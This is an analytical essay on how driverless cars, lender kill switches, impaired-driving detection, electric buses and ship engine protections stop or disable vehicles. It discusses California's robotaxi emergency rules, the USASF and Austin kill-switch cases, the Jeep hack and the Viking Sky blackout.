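*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey from two University of California campuses, lists eleven incidents. In one, from 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had its headlights off at night. The car moved forward again when the officer walked away, then stopped with its hazard lights on. In Austin, several robotaxis pulled over because of a storm and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Witnesses at a California Assembly hearing in 2024 described cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires,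 and one that drove away from officers during a traffic stop.

The survey shows that such things happen but not how often. Five of the eleven entries come from that one hearing, another is about a food delivery robot, and Tandon and colleagues call the list a small sample. They also seem to misread the Cruise crash, because they blame a sudden stop for harm the car caused when it moved again.

Tandon and colleagues' main argument is more convincing. A minimal risk condition is based on the assumption that a car reduces danger by moving less and that everyone else will work around it. But police, firefighters and road crews often take charge of a street and replace its normal rules, and a car that cannot recognise them can only stop or carry on. Tandon and colleagues want cars to estimate both what gestures and spoken instructions mean and whether the person giving them has the authority to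 do so.

One gesture-recognition system correctly recognized traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Even at that rate, if an officer waved 200 robotaxis through a junction, about six would misread the signal. The tests also used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, without smoke or a fire engine blocking the view. The system would presumably recognize the gestures just as often if they came from a prankster who had learned them.

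Regulators have mostly focused on coordination between emergency crews and robotaxi companies. NHTSA wrote to the companies in July 2026 about cars entering emergency scenes. A 2025 Texas law requires operators of driverless cars to obtain state authorisation and supply a plan for how first responders should deal with the cars. California's rules are more detailed.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

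The rules carry out a 2024 statute, Assembly Bill 1777. The San Francisco Fire Department welcomed it as "critical first steps", according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), its author. The DMV adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The duties for robotaxis in commercial service are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), whose first draft dates from the year before. The company must certify that:

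- a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials operates whenever a car is on the road, and somebody who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds;
- officials standing near the car can reach such a person through a two-way voice device, also within 30 seconds;
- its remote staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- it will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

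The 30-second limit covers only the wait for an answer. The officer still has to explain which car is in the way and where it should go, and the clause sets no deadline for moving it. A proposed state law would have added one. *SB 1246*, a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, describes a limit of five minutes to clear an obstructing car that can still drive, and 30 minutes if it needs a tow truck or a crew. Companies will also find the 30-second limit hardest to meet in an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when a quick answer matters most.

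The company must send out the order within two minutes, but the area doesn't have to be empty by then. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could drive into a closed block and out the other side before the order reached it.

In an earlier, stricter draft, California DMV (2026) defined an avoidance area as one where autonomous vehicles may not operate until the agency that closed it allows them back. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The change has some merit, because a flat ban would put a company in breach whenever one of its cars was stuck behind a fire engine inside the area. But the company can now comply by sending the right instruction, even if some cars are slow to act on it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that violations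 may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

Officials decide how long the order lasts and may extend it. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had argued for this because some emergencies close a road for days, while others end before the last crews have left.

An agency must also give notice that it wants to send these orders before it can rely on them. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information, so a fire department that first gives notice during a wildfire will probably be too late to use the orders for that fire.

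### Who counts as an official

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the terms for both sets of rules. Its open-ended definition of "emergency response official" includes dispatchers, first responders and peace officers. First responders are police, fire and emergency medical staff. But only police and firefighters have a stated right to use an override system in the car.

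| Person | May order the fleet out of an area | May direct the car through remote staff | May use the car's own override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer or firefighter | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the car has one |
| Paramedic | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Emergency dispatcher | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Tow-truck driver or road worker | Not named | Not named | Not named |

A paramedic in the Austin ambulance crew's position could therefore call the company and ask it to move the car or release it, but might need a police officer to use the override. The open-ended list helps in a disaster, when a park ranger or bus supervisor may be the only person in charge of a road, but whoever answers the phone has to decide whether such a caller qualifies.

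Remote staff must obey police during a traffic stop and may not make the car move until an officer tells them to. This rule would cover the 2022 headlight case if the staff are connected and the car doesn't set off by itself. Staff must also be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there with its autonomous functions inactive. Under one reading of the German Act, no operator can order the car to do this.

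The rules on orders to move are less clear. Under the German rules, the car must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, whereas the Californian clauses require only that remote staff can "cause" the car to move as an official directs. Tandon and colleagues note that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its remote staff only advise the car and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. If the car rejects their advice, they cannot make it move as California requires, and the company needs a remote driver or somebody at the scene.

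A car that always obeyed officers would satisfy the clause more easily, but it could not guard against their mistakes. Suppose an officer orders a robotaxi forward to let an ambulance through, without noticing a man lying in front of its far wheel. The car may be the only one that has detected him. Elsewhere the regulation lets a car depart from traffic law when safety requires it, which suggests that the car may also refuse the officer's order. But the regulation does not specify whether the officer's judgment or the car's should prevail when they conflict about the danger.

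### Moving the car by hand

The override duty applies only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system", and it does not oblige a company to fit one. A company that does must let police and firefighters use it to immobilise or move the car in an emergency, and must train them. SB 1246 would have required a manual override in every driverless commercial vehicle and also allowed tow operators and local incident technicians to use it.

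Even without an override, the company has to publish a First Responder Interaction Plan. California DMV lists what it must explain, including how to:

- approach the car safely and tell whether it is in autonomous mode;
- switch that mode off and confirm that it is off;
- disconnect the electrical power;
- drive the car out of the traffic lane or remove it some other way, with or without help from the remote staff.

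An officer can easily move a robotaxi that has a steering wheel, as in Austin. If the robotaxi was built without one, the crew needs remote staff, a tow truck or some special control to move it. Remote staff can help only if the mobile network is working.

A required override would work even with the network down and every remote assistant busy. But anyone standing near the car could use it, so a company with a good remote team may think it does more harm than good. That objection is strong on an ordinary night but weaker in an earthquake, when the remote team may be overloaded or unreachable.

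Crews also need to know that a stopped car will stay stopped. The DMV's earlier proposal included an indicator, readable from outside, that showed first responders when the car would remain stationary. The final rules require only a light inside the cabin that shows whether the autonomous technology is engaged. SFMTA objected that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and made emergency work more dangerous. Its complaint seems justified, because the driving system is also on while a car waits at a red light. Knowing that it is on does little to help a firefighter decide whether it is safe to run a hose in front of the car.

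### With a passenger on board

The plan must explain how to find out whether anybody is inside the car, how to help them out and where crews may cut into the car's body. But the clause on clearing an area applies to both empty and occupied cars, so the company must direct a car to leave or avoid the area even if its passenger is going to an address inside it.

Usually that is what the passenger would want. It is worse for someone heading to a hospital inside the area, and worse still for someone on foot who has called a car to get away from a fire, because the order keeps out what may be the only car on its way to them. An official could lift the order for that car or send help instead, but only if the company passes on the request. Remote staff who receive such a message should therefore check for waiting customers as well as passengers.

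The rules provide less for passengers than for emergency officials. The California DMV requires that passengers be able to talk to remote staff if a fault "or other conditions" endanger them, but the 30-second deadline applies only to emergency officials. The list of things a company must certify for a deployed robotaxi does not include a passenger stop button.

Robotaxis have emergency controls for passengers, though none resembles the red button in a factory. Baidu's emergency button calls an agent. Waymo's passengers can tell the car to pull over, and it then looks for a suitable place, much as with SAE's emergency lever. This is sensible as long as the passenger wants the car to stop and the car can find a good place, but neither is always true.

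### People who will not let the car go

Suppose two men stand in front of a robotaxi at night while a third tries the door. The car waits because it is designed not to drive at people, and it cannot distinguish a threat from a slow pedestrian. The passenger wants the car to drive away, so the stop button is no use. If pressing it made the car pull over and unlock its doors, it would help the attackers.

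A human driver might creep forward and expect the men blocking the car to jump aside. A "drive on" button could give a robotaxi passenger the same option, but passengers who were merely in a hurry could use it too. As an invented example, suppose that passengers press the button 1,000 times, that 20 of them are in real danger, and that one press in every 50 injures somebody. The button then helps at most 20 passengers and injures about 20 people, nearly all of them in front of cars whose passengers were only impatient. Genuine threats would have to make up a much larger share of the presses for the button to be worth having.

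If there is space behind it, the car could keep its doors locked, reverse, and turn round across a solid line with a remote assistant's approval. The assistant would be waiving only the rule about lane markings, and the car would still check for people in its path. If the men have surrounded the car, the assistant can only call the police, talk to the passenger and perhaps warn the men through the outside speaker that cameras are recording them, which may not be enough. A car that never pushes through people protects everyone else at some risk to its passenger, because anyone who knows it will stay put can trap it.

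Attackers may also claim to be police officers and demand that the company open the robotaxi's doors. Staff who are used to helping officials within seconds could then let the attackers in.

### A child who presses stop on a motorway

A seven-year-old riding along a motorway at 100 km/h beside a sleeping parent might press the stop button to see what it does. Braking in the lane would be the worst response. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be better, but the car would then stand beside fast traffic while somebody worked out that nothing was wrong. If the next exit is 2 km away, the car can reach it in 72 seconds at that speed.

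A passenger having a stroke may press the stop button once and be unable to speak, so the car can't safely ignore a press until somebody confirms it. From outside, that press looks the same as an accidental one. If 99 silent presses in 100 are accidents, driving on to the exit delays one patient by about a minute and spares 99 cars a wait on the shoulder. That seems reasonable for a stroke, since an ambulance can meet the car more easily at the exit. But if the cabin is filling with smoke, the car should take the shoulder at once and let the passengers out on the side away from the traffic.

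The car needs a little more information than a single press provides. It could move to the slow lane while a voice asks what is wrong, take the exit if nobody answers, and use the shoulder if it detects smoke or a passenger asks. The German Act would probably allow this, since the safest possible place to stop could well be beyond the exit.

Letting one passenger, such as a parent, cancel another's stop is risky when the two are strangers sharing a ride, because the person who cancels may be the one the other passenger was afraid of. Remote staff could keep the voice line open after a cancellation and ask each passenger to answer, though a frightened person may not answer truthfully while the other is listening.

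### Firefighters and impostors

The Californian clauses that create these powers do not specify how a company should check who is giving an order. An official may send a fleet order by any "commonly available" means of communication and describe the area by a street address or junction, so an ordinary telephone call seems to be enough. The number that emergency officials call is in the interaction plan, which the company must publish. A separate clause requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but it is aimed at cyber-attacks and does little to protect against a caller who convincingly impersonates an official.

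The omission is understandable, since each extra check will also stop some real firefighters. One obvious check is a shared code. If 5,000 police officers and firefighters know it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, there is a 39% chance that it leaks that year. Changing the code every month limits the damage from a leak but leaves more crews with last month's code. Personal electronic cards are harder to copy, and the company can cancel a lost one. But if one firefighter in 50 has left the card in another jacket or cannot use it with wet gloves on, one attempt in 50 fails. A crew called in from the next county to help with a large fire may have no cards at all.

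Different orders need different amounts of checking. A stop order needs very little on a city street, where anybody can already stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, but more on a motorway. Orders to unlock the doors or drive somewhere can let an impostor get to a passenger, so remote staff should look through the cameras, speak to the passenger and, if there is time, confirm with the 911 centre that it has sent a crew. Uniforms and flashing lights are useful signs that an order is genuine, but impostors can buy them.

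A false fleet order would affect far more cars than a false order to one car, but it is easier to check. There are few dispatch centres, they sign up in advance, and the company's staff can call them back on a number already on file. Calling back might take 30 of the 120 seconds the company has to act. If the lines are jammed, the company could send its cars away first and check afterwards, because obeying a false order to avoid a few blocks would leave some people without a ride, while ignoring a real one could put a robotaxi in the way of a fire engine. The company should check first if the order is to drive one occupied car to an unfamiliar place.

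Other states may set different rules, and there may be no national standard. California requires companies to certify that their driving systems meet the federal safety standards for the model year, "if any". A fire crew that crosses a state line could then find that the same model of robotaxi has a different telephone number, a different override or no override.

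## Remote disabling of cars against their drivers

Lenders disable cars to get paid, whereas a firefighter takes over a robotaxi to clear the street. A borrower whose car is disabled may have no other way to get to work. US car lenders have used remote kill switches on ordinary, human-driven cars since at least 2010, so there is a record of what happens when the person holding the switch makes a mistake or loses control of the switch.

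### The starter-interrupt device

In a petrol car, an electric starter motor turns the engine until it runs by itself, and then disengages. A starter-interrupt device, which the dealer or lender connects to the ignition system, can break the circuit that feeds this motor. Breaking the circuit while the engine is running does not affect power, steering or brakes, so the driver discovers the problem only when they next try to start the car.

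Disabling only the starter avoids most of the difficulty of stopping a moving vehicle. The lender doesn't need to know how fast the car is going or what is behind it, because the driver has already picked a place to stop. But this protection depends on the wiring, since a device that cut the fuel pump could stop the engine on a motorway. Even a correctly wired device could leave a car in a traffic lane if the engine stalled there and couldn't be restarted. An electric car has no starter motor, so its software would have to apply the same limit by keeping a parked car in "park".

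Remotely disabling a parked car can strand its driver somewhere suitable only for a short stop. In its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, EPIC (2017), a US privacy group, alleged that lenders used the devices to track borrowers, confine them within set boundaries and disable their cars "in remote or dangerous locations". The complaint named a lender, CAG Acceptance, and the device maker PassTime.

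Some borrowers have to enter a code that they receive after each monthly payment, according to Torque News, and lenders can also disable the starter remotely. If the payment app is down, a borrower who has paid can't get the code, so the car won't start. With remote disabling, a borrower who hasn't paid can still start the car outside network coverage, because the lender's command can't reach it.

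### Borrowers who were not in default

The best-documented errors come from USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of used-car dealers in the southeastern United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued it in August 2023. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2023), USASF treated borrowers as in default as soon as they missed a payment. For the first four days, the borrower's car beeped for ten seconds whenever it was turned on or off. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay.

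USASF admitted to the CFPB that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016, or nearly three times a day. In at least 5,200 cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 others, USASF had told the borrower it would not disable the car. It also sent more than 71,000 mistaken warnings. It blamed programming errors, poor communication between its systems and human error.

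The switches apparently responded correctly to USASF's commands. As with the Cruise robotaxi, the action was based on wrong information, in this case a payment record. The borrower usually had better information than the lender but could not use proof of payment to start the car.

USASF went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit, so the CFPB's case was never tested at trial. The court found the company liable by default and in November 2024 ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Those sums also cover other practices, such as charging borrowers twice for insurance. Belles reports in *Under the Hood* that the agency also accused other car lenders of "unfairly engaging devices that interfered with driving".

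Lenders say the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise turn away. A borrower with a poor credit record is a smaller risk if the lender can prompt payment with a beep and find the car if the borrower still doesn't pay. Disabling a car is also cheaper than sending someone to seize it, and a borrower who pays the next day keeps the car. This is a serious argument, since losing a car for a day is better than losing it for good or never getting one.

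The argument is weaker than it looks, because the switch also changes which bills people pay first. Somebody who needs the car to earn a wage will pay the car lender before the landlord, so part of the lender's lower risk may come at the expense of others. The argument also covers only borrowers who are actually behind on their payments. If a wrongful disabling costs a borrower $120 in wages and $100 for a tow truck, 7,500 of them cost borrowers $1.65 million, and the lender pays none of it unless a court or a contract requires it to. A lender that owed $220 for every mistake would have more reason to check the account before disabling the car.

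An emergency code that re-enabled the car for 24 hours would also help. The lender would lose one day of pressure on the borrower, who could drive a sick child to hospital without first arguing about a payment.

### Austin, 2010

The Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted its cars with devices that could block the starter, and sound the horn to help repossession agents find hidden cars. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had fired. Police said that in February and March 2010 he logged in with a former colleague's password and disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns.

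Customers missed work and paid for tow trucks. Some disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. The dealership first thought the cars had mechanical faults, although staff had already noticed strange changes in the business records, including the recorded sale of a 2009 car to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Police traced the intrusion to the man's computer after somebody ordered $130,000 worth of parts from the device maker.

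The dealership had a reason to disable a few cars whose buyers were behind on their payments, but anyone with the password could disable all of them. Requiring an overdue account before each command would have been a weak safeguard, because the intruder could edit the accounts. A limit on the number of commands would have been harder to get around. If the system had required a second person's approval for more than five commands a day, an intruder acting alone would have needed 20 days to disable 100 cars, and the first complaints would have come in while most of the cars still worked.

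### The Jeep attack

The device in Austin could only block a start, so nobody lost power on the road. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that an attacker could disable a moving car, by taking control of functions in a Jeep over the internet while journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway. In his account, quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015), the transmission stopped working in front of a lorry, and he rolled the Jeep down an exit ramp and got it working again by switching the ignition off and on. The researchers could also disable the brakes and, at lower speeds, kill the engine.

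Many people criticised the demonstration for endangering other drivers. Fortune (2015) agreed that the researchers could have used a test track or an empty car park, but argued that this should not distract from carmakers' weak security. A few days later, Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update.

The attackers disabled the Jeep through its internet connection and the electronics that already controlled the car, although Fiat Chrysler had not sold it with a remote kill switch. A lender can therefore choose a device that blocks only the next start and still not know the worst an intruder could do, because that depends on what else in the car the intruder can reach through the same connection.

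Fiat Chrysler had to deliver the recall's software update on a memory stick, through the owner or a dealer, and any car whose owner ignored the recall kept the fault. A carmaker that can update its cars remotely can fix such a fault in days, but this requires permanent access to their software.

### The impaired-driving statute

A car can also disable itself without a command from outside. In November 2021, Congress ordered a safety standard that would require new passenger cars to detect impaired drivers and act on it. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reproduces the text of section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. It allows two kinds of technology, or a combination:

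- The car can "passively monitor the performance of a driver" to identify accurately whether the driver may be impaired.
- The car can passively and accurately detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre.

In both cases, the car must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything. That excludes ignition interlocks, the breath testers that some convicted drunk drivers must use before their cars will start.

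Opponents call this the kill-switch law. The name is partly fair, since the technology would disable a car against its driver's wishes. But the car would do this based on its own sensors, and the statute gives no one outside the car a means of shutting it down. Even a hostile column, The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), concedes that the law does not let police shut down every car or require a car to switch itself off on the interstate. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responds to social-media posts that claimed otherwise.

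NHTSA was due to issue the final rule by November 2024, though the statute allows up to three more years. The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. By late October 2026, it had not formally proposed a rule, according to The Blaze. The law is still in place. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Thomas Massie's amendment to cut off funding for the rule, Hoodline (2026) reports. A separate repeal bill remained in committee when CBT News covered the missed deadline. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, pressed the agency to implement the law in full.

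In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. These deaths are the argument for alcohol detection in cars, but NHTSA knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately, and it considers the error rate near the legal limit unacceptably high.

Even a very small error rate would affect a lot of people. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. The figures in the table are calculated as if every car had the technology and it caught every impaired driver.

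| Sober trips wrongly blocked | Wrongful blocks a year | Share of all blocked drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.27 billion | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 2% |

At an error rate of one in 1,000, someone making 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year, and most of the people whose cars would not start would be sober. For 99.9% accuracy, NHTSA gives a lower estimate of "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year, including impaired drivers whom the system misses. The lower figure would make sense while few cars had the technology. If one car in 20 had it, the system would wrongly block drivers about 11 million times a year.

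If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, blocking a car only after the driver fails both tests would reduce wrongly blocked sober trips to one in a million, or 227,000 a year. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a camera that mistakes a driver's eye condition for drunkenness will make the same mistake a minute later and every morning after that. A few people might therefore find their cars almost unusable.

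I still don't think these numbers are enough to reject the law. If the technology prevented all 12,429 deaths and wrongly blocked 227 million trips, there would be about 18,000 wrongful blocks for each life saved. Most would delay people or make them pay for a taxi. The law would cause more deaths than it prevented only if more than one in 18,000 wrongful blocks led to a death. That seems unlikely in a city with ambulances, but more likely on a farm an hour from the nearest hospital.

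The word "limit" in the statute allows a compromise. The system could cap the car's speed at 30 km/h instead of preventing it from starting. An injured person could then reach a hospital 10 km away in 20 minutes, which would help with the case that worried the man in the focus group, where somebody is bleeding to death and the only driver has had two beers. A seriously drunk driver could also use the car, but would do less damage at 30 km/h. On a fast road, however, the slow car would itself be a hazard.

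Even when a system correctly detects an impaired driver, it is hard to act on that once the car is moving. NHTSA thinks that preventing a car from setting off is likely to work, but warns that stopping one in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". An ordinary car also has no automated driving system to take it to the shoulder.

### Ruter's test of electric buses

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested whether a manufacturer could disable its buses. It put two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could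 reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable.

Ruter found a way Yutong could disable its buses remotely, but found no evidence that it ever had. Fortune (2025) carried a report that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", which leaves out that qualification. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) criticises a German outlet for claiming that 850 buses could be remotely controlled from China. Nobody could steer the buses remotely, and their cameras were not online. According to Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, Yutong said that it encrypts vehicle data, uses it only for maintenance and allows no access without the customer's authorisation.

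One remedy is to cut the vehicle's connection. Ruter found only one route from outside to the bus's critical functions, which makes it fairly easy to isolate, and it was building firewalls and a way to delay updates for inspection. But Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *Et SIM-kort fra eller til løser ikke sikkerhetsutfordringen*, warn against assuming that removing a SIM card is enough. They write that the 2025 test did not show this and that more tests were due in autumn 2026. A vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a satellite receiver or a SIM built into a chip. Some Finnish operators have already disconnected their Yutong buses. An official at Helsinki's transport authority said in MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* that these operators lose remote fault diagnosis and may have trouble with warranty repairs.

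The weakness extends beyond Chinese buses. An executive at the Danish operator Movia told reporters that anyone with access to the software of an online electric bus or car could in principle deactivate it. Norway's transport ministry writes in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) that the problem could affect all modern buses, including diesel ones. It considers a Chinese cyber-attack on China's own brands unlikely. It is more concerned that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, because the army and the civil authorities would need those buses in a war or an evacuation. RSIS (2026), a security-studies institute in Singapore, suggests that an attacker might disable public transport to weaken a country before an invasion.

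Buying buses from several manufacturers makes a city less likely to lose most of its fleet at once, but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each manufacturer has a 1% chance in a given year of disabling all its buses, either deliberately or because of a break-in. A city that buys 60% of its buses from one manufacturer has at least a 1% chance of losing more than half its fleet. If it buys equal shares from five, it has nearly a 5% chance of losing some buses, but it loses more than half only if at least three manufacturers fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 if the failures are independent. They might not be, because Ruter's experts also found flaws, now fixed, in an update platform that Yutong shared with other customers.

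### Whom the car should obey

Remote disabling has better uses than collecting debts. Okdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that General Motors says its OnStar service can prevent a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idling speed while leaving the brakes and steering working. The same function could end a police chase. A driver fleeing at 150 km/h and the police cars behind endanger everyone nearby. Slowing the car gradually is safer than ramming it, and the police can shield it from traffic with their own vehicles. If they have picked the wrong car, its driver can still steer to the shoulder.

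Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, objects to building vehicles that obey outsiders against their users. He makes the general argument in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012) and applies it to cars in *The problem with self-driving cars* (2015). The second essay starts with the question of whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save a crowd. Doctorow points out that a car that would do so has to stop its owner from changing that part of its program. A lender's switch needs the same protection, because it would be useless if the borrower could remove it.

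The manufacturer therefore has to treat the user as an opponent and lock the software against them. But the lock makes it harder for the owner to find out what else the car is doing, or to remove an intruder from its software. Laws against breaking digital locks can discourage independent researchers from looking for flaws, so criminals may find them first. Anyone who steals the controller's password gains control of a car designed so that the person inside can't override it. This risk lasts as long as the car does, even if the original lender or police force never abuses its power.

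The Austin case is close to a textbook example. Breivik and Tjomsland describe the same dependence for a bus operator. The manufacturer encrypts its updates and protects them as intellectual property, so the operator has to trust the manufacturer's account of what they do. The Jeep case fits less well, because nobody had designed the car to accept commands from outsiders. Giving all owners control of their cars would not have closed the Jeep's security hole, though it might have made the hole easier for others to find.

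Doctorow's argument is weakest where the user endangers other people. A drunk driver's control over the car threatens the family in the oncoming lane, who never agreed to that risk. It also matters who has the power to disable the car. An alcohol sensor that works entirely inside the car gives outsiders no switch to take over, although the manufacturer would still have to lock it against tampering. An anti-theft switch can give control to the owner alone, because the driver it stops is a thief.

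A switch that lets police stop a car during a chase is harder to defend than an emergency stop inside the car, because it has to work remotely and against the owner's wishes. If it is useful in one car in 10,000 each year, the other 9,999 carry the same risk of misuse with no benefit. Requiring a judge's approval for each order would restrain the police, but a chase may end before the judge responds, and the requirement would not stop a thief with a stolen password.

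## The Viking Sky and Dali engine shutdowns

Marine diesel engines have protection systems that stop them automatically when, for example, the oil pressure falls too low, because running without oil soon wrecks the bearings. On 23 March 2019, these systems stopped every working engine on the cruise ship Viking Sky in a storm off Norway. The ship, with 1,374 people aboard, drifted to within a ship's length of running aground.

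### From the first shutdown to the last rock

Viking Sky's diesel engines drive generators, which power the electric motors that turn the propellers. In *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) reports that the ship had four diesel engines in two separate engine rooms. Engine 3 had been out of action for a week with a broken turbocharger. This left the ship without the spare power required for passenger ships, so NSIA concludes that it should have stayed in port. The forecast for Hustadvika, a stretch of coast notorious for its rough seas, was a storm with waves of 8 to 11 m.

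| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:37 pm | Oil pressure drops in engine 4, and the control system moves some of its load to engines 1 and 2; the alarm clears within a minute |
| 1:45 pm | Engine 4 stops, followed a few seconds later by engine 2 |
| 1:56 pm | The engineers restart engine 2 |
| 1:58 pm | Engines 1 and 2 stop, and the ship loses propulsion and steering |
| 2:00 pm | The captain sends a Mayday and orders the crew to drop both anchors |
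| 2:12 pm | The engineers start pumping oil into the engines' tanks |
| 2:22 pm | Engine 2 supplies power again |
| 2:27 pm | The ship drifts over a rock charted at a depth of 10 m |
| 2:37 pm | Both propulsion motors are working, and the ship can make 1 to 5 knots |

The wind averaged 24 m/s (86 km/h) around the time of the blackout. Both anchors dragged, which is unsurprising because the design rules for anchors are based on use in a harbour or sheltered water. The ship drifted at about 4 knots, covering roughly 2.6 nautical miles in the 39 minutes it took to restore both motors. Its hull reached 6.5 m below the surface when it passed over the rock, which would have left 3.5 m of clearance in a flat sea, but the waves were 8 to 9 m high.

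The first helicopter arrived about 25 minutes after the power came back, and the first tug more than two hours later. Without the restart, the ship would have run aground before either arrived. The accident injured 19 passengers and killed nobody.

### Oil that moved with the ship

Each engine draws its lubricating oil from a shallow tank underneath it, through a pipe near one end. When the ship rolls and pitches, the oil moves back and forth. If there is too little oil, this exposes the mouth of the pipe, the pump sucks in air and the pressure falls. The engine's controller first gives an alarm and slows the engine. If the pressure stays critically low for four seconds, the controller stops the engine.

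| Engine | Oil on delivery in 2017 | Oil on the morning of the accident | Minimum listed by the shipyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 m³ | 3.1 m³ | 5.0 m³ |
| 2 | 6.8 m³ | 3.0 m³ | 6.7 m³ |
| 4 | 6.2 m³ | 3.0 m³ | 5.0 m³ |

The Maritime Executive (2019) reported from the interim investigation that the Viking Sky's crew kept the lubricating oil tanks at 28 to 40% of capacity, whereas MAN, the engine manufacturer, recommended 68 to 75%. Oil circulating in the running engines explains some of the difference from the delivery figures, but the tanks were still far too empty. Even the shipyard's minimum was meant only to keep the oil in good condition and did not account for rolling.

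When the first engine stopped, the ship was rolling about 10 degrees and pitching about 1 degree. The SOLAS convention, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires essential machinery to work while a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees at the same time. NSIA had the research institute SINTEF Ocean simulate the recorded motion with the oil at the highest level that MAN recommends. In the simulation, the mouth of the pipe stayed about 20 cm below the surface of the oil, so fuller tanks would probably have prevented the accident.

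But filling the tanks would not have been enough to meet SOLAS. In SINTEF Ocean's worst case within the SOLAS limits, the pipe drew in only air for about four seconds even at MAN's highest level. The shipyard's simulation showed the pipe partly exposed for about a second, which the shipyard considered acceptable because the engine would stop only after four seconds of low pressure. Lloyd's Register, the classification society (a body that sets and checks technical rules for ships) that approved the design, found exposures of up to five seconds and called them negligible.

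NSIA disagrees with both, and its case is stronger. MAN added the four-second delay so that harmless fluctuations in pressure would not stop an engine. The yard took the delay to mean that the pipe could draw in air for up to four seconds. According to MAN, drawing in air even briefly can keep the pressure low for longer than that, and the pipe must stay covered at all times.

The same weakness had already contributed to the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro in a hurricane near the Bahamas in October 2015. The ship took on a list that probably exposed its oil suction pipe, and the engine stopped. All 33 people aboard died.

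### The first engine and the last

Each shutdown on Viking Sky made sense for that engine, because running without oil could have destroyed it, and an engine that stops in time can run again once someone restores the oil. Losing one engine for a few minutes hardly matters when three others are running. Engine 2 stopped again at 8:46 that evening for the same reason, but this time engines 1 and 4 were running, so the ship kept its power.

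The harm from shutting down an engine therefore depends on how many engines are still running and how close the ship is to the rocks. The protection systems measured neither, and they applied the same limit to the last engine as to the first. Similarly, each robotaxi in a blackout may stop without accounting for the hundreds already stopped in the road.

Separate engine rooms didn't prevent the Viking Sky's blackout either, because they protect against a fire or flood that disables one room. All the running engines were low on lubricating oil and rolling with the ship, so this was a common-cause failure. NSIA thinks the ship might have blacked out even with engine 3 running, if that engine's oil tank had been as low as the others.

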